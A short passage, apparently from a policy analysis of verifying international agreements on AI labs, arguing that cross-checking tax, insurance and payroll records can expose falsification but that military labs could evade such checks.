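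A lab that falsifies its records also has to make them agree with each other. A Chinese lab, for example, would need its tax and insurance files to match. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about financial audits, which they treat as a supplement to stronger checks. Forging documents is possible, but it is harder when whistleblowers can report it.

A military laboratory could avoid most of these difficulties by paying loyal staff through an ordinary army payroll, so an agreement that relied on matching records to find secret state projects would give its members false confidence.
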